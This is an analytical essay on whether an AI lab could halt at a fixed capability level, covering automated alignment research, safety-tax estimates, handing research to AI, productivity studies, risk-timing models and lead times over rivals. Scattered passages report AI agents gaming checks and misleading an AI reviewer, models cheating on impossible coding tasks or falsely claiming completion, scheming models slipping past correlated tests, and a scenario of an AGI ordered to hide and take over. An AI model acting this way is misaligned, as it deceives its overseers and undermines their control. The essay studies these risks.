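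For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. The conditions favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for the humans, but took about as long. Although the agents' time included running the experiments, this pace is still far too slow for the three-month plan.

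A smaller trial in the same paper is closer to what a capped lab would want. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one, at least when people already know which failures to test for. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

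Cheating was less of a problem this time. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most of them, the system resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans.

Agents seem worse at inventing something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test was narrow, since it covered capability research and used only one technique for comparison. The result is still discouraging if alignment needs new ideas and not just better tuning of old ones.

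Results from everyday work at OpenAI are also mixed. Its agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The company still describes humans as central to AI development.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, gives AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so scientists still do part of the work. An interview statement is also weaker evidence than the measurements needed to show that AI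 has already made a leading lab much faster.

### Whether safety research can keep up

If AI makes research much faster, it might help capability research more than safety research. Carlsmith thinks the safety feedback loop can benefit comparably, but that it has to outpace the capability loop or help restrain it. He doesn't expect this to happen by default. But he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried to use it, since it may be the most powerful tool available.

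Some people think AI labour will be either unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Others doubt that ordinary humans could make that progress, and want a long pause to develop enhanced humans, for example with brain-computer interfaces. Carlsmith attributes roughly this view to MIRI's leadership.

A more practical objection is that capability work is easier to check than alignment work. A lab can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely run the equivalent test for alignment, because it would mean putting a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how informative they are.

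Alignment feedback may also slow down as AI takes on longer tasks. The agents in the August experiment could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when a model has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Some critics of Carlsmith deny that a safety feedback loop exists. They expect each advance in capability to put safety further behind, and think that only a halt could reverse this.

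Capability research has easier feedback than safety research, which is partly an argument for a cap. If a lab holds capability fixed, its safety research no longer has to be faster than its capability research and only has to make progress. The drawback is that the AI systems doing the research stop improving too. And if the lab's rivals haven't stopped, its safety research still has to be faster than their capability research.

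The amount of safety work required may also change with the level of capability. Researchers call the extra resources needed to make a technology safe a *safety tax*. The tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. Plausibly, the tax is low for AI about as smart as people, because such AI has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would peak with mildly to moderately superhuman AI, then fall once very capable systems had worked out a good general theory of alignment. In that case, a lab that stopped at human level would stop just before the peak, which seems a sensible time to do the research. The lab would still face the peak if it resumed scaling.

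Greenblatt measures a similar tax relative to capability research. The tax could be close to zero if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could be ten times the capability effort. At ten times, a capability step that takes one month of research would need ten months of safety research at the same rate. Redwood Research's essay gives one reason to expect the tax to fall over time. Compared with capability work, safety work probably benefits more from extra thinking relative to extra computation, and AI would make thinking abundant before computation.

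### What standard would do for a handover

People can't check each step of research done at 100 times human speed, so a lab with three months would have to hand over much of the work to AI early. An AI that is bad at conceptual reasoning could spoil that handover even if it isn't scheming. In this debate, conceptual reasoning means thinking well about questions that no quick experiment or proof can settle, such as whether a safety test measures the right thing, or whether a lab should spend its next month on alignment or on staying ahead.

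This could go wrong, for example, when an AI combines evidence from several tests. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. If all five have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20 percent. An AI that assumed independence in the second case would report a risk about 600 times too low, even if it had described each test correctly.

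Human scientists make this sort of mistake too, and whole fields have been wrong for long periods. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. In alignment research, however, a lab that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be those the judges miss. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less informative. An agent may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to check for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

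Current models show a cruder form of the problem. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch many errors like these fairly easily, but they would have more trouble spotting the mistake in a persuasive argument about how a superintelligence will behave.

There are two main ideas for making agents reliable at such work. Developers could train them on questions that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to questions that people can't. Or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues don't think either is ready. The first requires predicting how the skill will carry over, and existing versions of the second have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

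Greenblatt is more optimistic. He has suggested that AI with judgement comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough, although these four AI researchers disagree with one another a lot. If he is right, the AI needs to reason about as well as a very good human researcher, and to keep doing so when nobody can check its work, but it doesn't need to have reached the correct view of alignment before the handover.

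Besides good judgement, Greenblatt's standard in Redwood Research's essay requires that the AI isn't scheming, really tries to do what people want on long and confusing tasks, and remains open to human correction. It doesn't have to be perfect, because it can work on its own faults and those of its successors. If it is good enough for each generation to be better aligned and wiser than the last, it is in what Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unsure how hard it is to get into.

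Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks, given a good start, at more than 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead, though he adds a question mark to the figure. The essay mostly treats preventing scheming as a separate problem, so the overall chance of success depends heavily on how likely a good start is. If that likelihood were 60 percent and every bad start ended in failure, a 90 percent chance of success after a good start would give 54 percent overall. Greenblatt also says that a rushed handover poses huge risks and that he would much rather have more time.

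If labs trained AI specifically to reason better about conceptual questions, a weaker model might be good enough to do the alignment research, which would leave more time for testing. But labs have little commercial reason to do this, because customers can't easily compare models on questions whose answers may take a decade to emerge. The training might also backfire, since a model that reasons better about strategy could be better at scheming, or at helping the people who run the lab seize power.

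Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. His plan doesn't keep that cap after the handover, so it only partly resembles a capability sufficiency argument. The AIs would then have to protect people from rival projects, by slowing the rivals down or staying ahead of them. Staying ahead would mean building stronger AI, and the AIs would decide when to do it.

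## Whether present systems already supply the benefits people want

A lab that wants AI for medicine, prosperity and scientific knowledge may be able to stop well before it has a system that can do alignment research. Doctors can test a drug without trusting the AI that designed it, and the capability needed for goals like these mostly doesn't depend on how capable other labs' systems are. These should be among the easiest goals to secure at a fixed level of capability.

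### AI that is limited by design

Several researchers have proposed ways to get most of AI's benefits without building general-purpose agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing the development of AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. He would instead build *tool AI*, meaning systems that people direct and that lack at least one of those properties. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold is superhuman at that task, but it isn't general and doesn't act on its own. In the conclusion, he calls limited AI "an enormous boon to humanity" and leaves open going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

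Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each do a bounded job, such as designing a circuit, and then stop. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain data and estimate how likely different answers to a question are, but wouldn't pursue goals in the world.

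Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, promises in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* to build systems that are mostly specific to one domain and have limited autonomy. He expects a "medical superintelligence" within a few years and thinks it would be easier to contain than a general one. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

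Most of these proposals limit the kind of AI a lab builds more than how capable it is. A medical superintelligence would be far better at medicine than anything in use when Suleyman wrote, so building one counts as scaling. Microsoft also announced its plan just as it was freed from a cap, set by its contract with OpenAI, on the size of the models it could train. Suleyman described the cap to Fortune (2025) as "a big limitation".

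The limits may also be hard to keep. Anyone can turn a question-answering system into a crude agent by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. Some of the benefits may need autonomy, too. A drug programme involves years of planning experiments and changing course when they fail. If people have to make all those decisions, research will speed up, but perhaps not by much.

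### What programmers have got out of AI

The argument that present systems are enough depends on a different claim, that people have used only a small part of what those systems can do. This is the "product overhang" that Reed's interviewee described. Software is a good place to test the claim, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

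To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This gave an increase of 1.46 times. They think the full effect is between 1.46 and 2.09 times, because their method can't detect benefits that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review.

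Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 percent, but most of the measured gain came as developers used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. Developers who used AI didn't clearly gain more than non-users when new models came out.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the company had capability it wasn't using. After the last model release, only 36 developers in the comparison were working without AI, so a real effect would have been easy to miss. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written also rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so developers may have used AI more because it had become worth using.

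Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found clearer gains from better tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the closer they looked to a finished product, the smaller the gain became:

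| What they counted | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more.

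The likely reason for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, test and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is very low. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human work matter equally to a release. If a team has *x* times its usual amount of code and *h* times its usual human work, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

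output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If a team has 2.8 times the code but does no extra human work, its output rises by 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. If the team also doubles its human work, 2.8 times the code gives about 2.3 times the output.

A model that only wrote code faster would therefore be worth almost nothing to this team. But the example doesn't show whether the team needs stronger AI, because the team could either reorganise its reviewing around the models it has or wait for a model good enough to review and release software without people.

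The company that He and colleagues studied took the first route. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Fewer of the human reviews included a written comment. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, so quality probably didn't collapse, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

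Medicine has a similar gap between capability and use. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at most. The system was not yet in production when he wrote. AI may already be good enough at diagnosis, with the remaining work being to run trials, win approval and get it into clinics. But there is still no cure for Alzheimer's disease, and using today's models more widely might not produce one.

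### When further gains stop being worth the risk

Stronger AI would probably bring benefits that present systems can't. Someone could still reasonably stop if the danger of pursuing those extra benefits outweighed them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out when this would be true.

In his simplest model, each year AI makes people 10 percent richer but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of spending, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person spends about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of spending. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A year of life eventually becomes worth 10 years of spending,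 and society should then stop.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent. If γ is 1, every doubling of income is worth the same amount, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it shouldn't start in either case. Jones says these risk figures are made up, but the model shows that "enough" can be a modest level of wealth.

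A simpler example shows what could change the answer. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, a year at *c* times today's income is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year at today's income is therefore worth 6, and no increase in income can raise that above 7. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and present AI would double their incomes once everyone uses it well. A stronger system would multiply their incomes by 20 but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone at once.

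| Choice | Value of a year | Years left | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6.5 | 40 | 100% | 260 |
| Build the stronger system | 6.95 | 40 | 90% | 250 |
| Build, and it doubles the years left | 6.95 | 80 | 90% | 500 |
| Stop, and present AI doubles the years left | 6.5 | 80 | 100% | 520 |

If the stronger system only makes people richer, stopping is better. Even infinite wealth would raise the value of building to only 252. But if the stronger system also gave people two more years of life, building would be slightly better than stopping, and if it doubled their remaining years, building would be much better. If limited AI could extend life just as much, stopping would be better. The choice therefore depends mainly on how many years of life the stronger system could add beyond what limited AI could.

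Jones finds the same thing in a fuller model, where the risk comes all at once. When γ is 2, AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies accepting a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even immediate infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent. If the faster-growth AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because a longer life offsets the risk of death more directly than money can.

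In this model, caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would accept less risk.

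### What delay costs

Longer life is also central to the best-known recent case against waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Both limits count only people alive today, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

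That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In practice developers could wait while safety research lowers the risk, though people would go on dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate with it, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's model implies that developers should launch once that risk falls to

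(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + *r*).

He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, developers should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent. They would wait eight months if the risk started at 20 percent and a little over nine years if it started at 50 percent.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of short delays. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year), but Bostrom's model uses 2.5 percent. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. At the current death rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 percent risk, and reducing the risk from 20 percent to that level would take around eleven years. The correct delay is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate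 as it ages, but it is much longer than eight months.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, when the easier problems run out.

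In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If developers could choose when to build it, they would build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This is nearly the opposite of stopping at present systems, because the pause comes after the dangerous capability exists and is meant to prepare for launch.

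Limited AI could change this result by reducing the harm of waiting. If AGI were available now with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause in Bostrom's model would be 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the pause would grow to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 if people also cared more about the distant future. He accepts that such medicine could come from AI weaker than AGI or from specialised systems, as Aguirre and Suleyman hope.

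Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. But the same steps would slow down treatments that a superintelligence designed. If trials take a fixed ten years, patients still get a cure a year later when it is discovered a year later, so the delay causes just as many deaths. If hospitals and regulators already have more promising drugs than they can test, a system that discovers drugs faster won't save many more people until they can run more trials.

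## How long a level stays enough while others continue

If a lab caps its capabilities while rivals continue, their progress determines how long its level stays enough for goals that stronger rivals can undo or overtake, such as network security and alignment research.

*Lead time* is how long the nearest rival would take to reach the leader's present level. The rival may have to go further than that before it can undo what the capped system has achieved, which gives the lab some extra time. The work therefore has to satisfy

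T ≤ ℓ + d,

where T is the time the work takes, ℓ is the lead time, and d is the time the rival then needs to get from the leader's level to the harmful one. If the rival can do the harm with a weaker model than the leader's, d is negative.

Suppose a lab stops with a nine-month lead while its rivals' capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 for the length of software tasks AI can complete. The closest rival starts 9 / 3.6 = 2.5 doublings behind, at a little under a fifth of the lab's level, and catches up in nine months. If it needs a model four times as capable as the lab's to break through the lab's defences, that takes two more doublings, or 7.2 months. The lab then has 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 months to finish.

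| Level at which the rival can undo the work | Time the lab has |
|---|---|
| Half the capped level | 5.4 months |
| The capped level | 9 months |
| 4 times the capped level | 16.2 months |
| 10 times | 21 months |
| 100 times | 33 months |

Even a very large margin of safety does not last long against a rival whose capability grows exponentially. If only a model 100 times as capable could undo a result, that result would last less than three years. To last ten years, it would have to withstand a model about two billion times as capable, if the trend continued. Task length is also only a rough measure of danger, and nobody knows how large an increase in it a given defence could withstand.

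The three-month research plan fits within a nine-month lead, at least in theory. A ten-year halt like Plan A's is longer than any period in the table, so it requires rivals to stop too.

### How far apart the labs are

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that stops alone has only its lead over the other US companies. With a lead of three months instead of nine, the lab in the example would have 10.2 months before a rival reached four times its level.

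Such estimates can quickly become outdated. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because a model can do well on general benchmarks but be further behind at hacking.

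Outside researchers have mostly measured the lag of *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Another Epoch AI finding, shared by gmays as *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, gives the average since 2023 for all Chinese models, open or closed.

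The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, including a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attacks, though the second figure rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor still six to seven months behind, so it isn't clear that the gap is closing.

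These comparisons may understate the real lead because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's recently published charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above anything the company has released. If a leader holds each model back for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a three-month gap between their releases means a real gap of six months. But followers may hold models back too.

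The estimates also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas lead time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. It may be faster because it can copy the leader, or slower because it has fewer chips.

### The falling cost of a given level

As time passes, more rivals can reach the capped level, because it takes less computation to get there. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, then three years later an equally capable one would take

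10²⁶ / 6³ = 10²⁶ / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations.

That is about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates the Chinese company Z.ai used in 2025 to train GLM-4.7. Many companies would be able to afford a training run that only a few can afford today.

Estimates of the rate differ a lot, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times, or a little under twofold a year. The Epoch AI estimate that Raffel cites, a halving every eight months, falls in between.

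| Estimated rate | Saving after three years | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Halving every eight months (Epoch AI, cited by Raffel) | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 44-fold in six years (Patel and Han) | 6.7 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, a technique might save 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations. Because many improvements help small runs less, a rival with a small budget may also not get the full sixfold saving.

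Real models give some idea of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level can fall. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148 and took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. The estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from other companies' models.

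The labs' own accounts support this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the company's models going back to Claude 1. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in computation. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

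Kaplan's figures also suggest how much a lab can gain without training a larger base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. So a rival that can't afford a bigger model may still catch up by training the one it has for longer.

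Chips still matter, since finding better algorithms takes a lot of experiments. A lab with many chips will tend to find an improvement first, and others then benefit from it without running the failed experiments themselves.

### How followers catch up

A lab that is behind can learn from a leading lab's published methods, train on its models' answers, or steal its work. In Patel and Han's experiment, the whole 44-fold gain came from methods and data that anyone could obtain. A lab that stops scaling can also stop publishing, but its competitors can still use what it has already published.

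Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, called *distillation*, lets a company with less computing power skip much of the search for good training methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Yet Z.ai's models have been only months behind.

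Distillation probably explains some of this, but nobody has shown how much. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation mainly helps with the last step, from a strong model to a near-frontier one. It also credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers and substantial computing power of their own.

Stopping affects these routes differently. A rival can distil its way to about the level of the best model it has access to, but then it has nothing better to learn from. If the rival in the first example doubled its capability every 3.6 months while catching up and every 7.2 months after that, it would reach four times the capped level after 9 + 14.4 = 23.4 months, instead of 16.2. Lifland and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for slowing down American labs by law, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil, and worse algorithms and models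 to steal.

The effect is much smaller if only one lab stops, because its American competitors would soon have better models that followers could learn from.

Theft can eliminate the lead time immediately. If someone steals the capped model's parameters four months after the stop, the thief is already at the capped level and needs 7.2 months to reach four times that level, so the lab has 11.2 months in total instead of 16.2. But a lab that isn't training a successor has more time to protect its current model. Anthropic gave better security for its model's parameters as one of the two main reasons for delaying its next training run in November 2026. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter guessed that the company could afford the delay because American labs had made distillation harder and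 Chinese labs were falling behind. This guess fits Barry's October figure better than Raschka's December one.

Amodei and his critics agree that the United States has a lead but disagree about what it is enough for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses Amodei's claim that the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take a slowdown far longer than the lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Both can be right, because a lead of 6 to 12 months is enough for better security and several rounds of testing but not for a decade-long research programme.

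### Defending against a stronger system

A capped lab could escape the deadline if its system produced defences that held against stronger systems. Software is the most promising area for this because defenders can search their own code for flaws before an attacker sees it, then send each fix to every copy of the program.

Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model, the company set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software first. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*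 (2026). In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent, by late May. A typical patch took two weeks. Many of the reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic allows before it makes a flaw public, and some maintainers may have patched flaws without announcing it. But other maintainers were overloaded with reports even before Mythos. Anthropic concluded that security is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast they can find them.

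The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security. He thought it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, criticised Anthropic for withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos's ability, the defenders never had a head start. However, AISI tested both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

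Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. AESOP Academy (2026), summarising a report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, says that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack three weeks after Mythos did. Three weeks is barely enough time for an average patch and much shorter than the 90-day disclosure period.

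But defenders needed a lead over open-weight models more than over OpenAI, which could monitor how customers used GPT-5.5 and ban those who misused it. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. The institute therefore treats the open-weight lag as the time defenders have to prepare. For Mythos, a lag of four to seven months would run out between August and November 2026. The institute warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. Still, the lead time in the condition should be the lead over whoever is likely to do the harm, which may be longer than the lead over the nearest competitor.

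Defenders also have to get each fix to users, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the web browser Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker with a model like this doesn't need to match the defender's skill at finding flaws, because the defender has already found them.

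Defence is harder when the attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's can't. Extra layers of defence help if they fail independently but, as with tests for scheming, they achieve little if they all share a weakness, here one that the defender's model can't find.

A lab that has stopped training can also use the freed chips to run more copies of its model. This should help with flaws that are hard to find only because there is so much code. It won't help with a kind of attack that none of the copies would think of. Proofs that the code is secure would work better against those attacks, where people can produce them.

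Biology is less favourable to the defender. Developers can send a software patch to a billion machines in days, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and a billion injections. Western countries approved their first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but it still took longer than the nine-month lead in the example. Work on a specific vaccine also can't start until someone has identified the pathogen.

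Some protection doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. Good masks and air filters stop airborne particles whether a novice or a superintelligence designed the virus, and governments could stockpile them now without waiting for better AI. So the minimum sufficient level of AI capability for this part of biological defence may be quite low, and the difficulty is the time needed to equip billions of people.

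### When everyone's AI is aligned

The deadline could still matter if rivals solved alignment too. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, has argued that the danger could continue even then. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions, partly because this is easier than giving them good values and partly because the owners like power. He also doubts that the first owner will use its AGI to stop everyone else, since the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war. AGIs capable of improving themselves would then spread to more owners. Eventually one owner might tell its AGI to hide, become stronger and take over, since whoever struck first would probably win.

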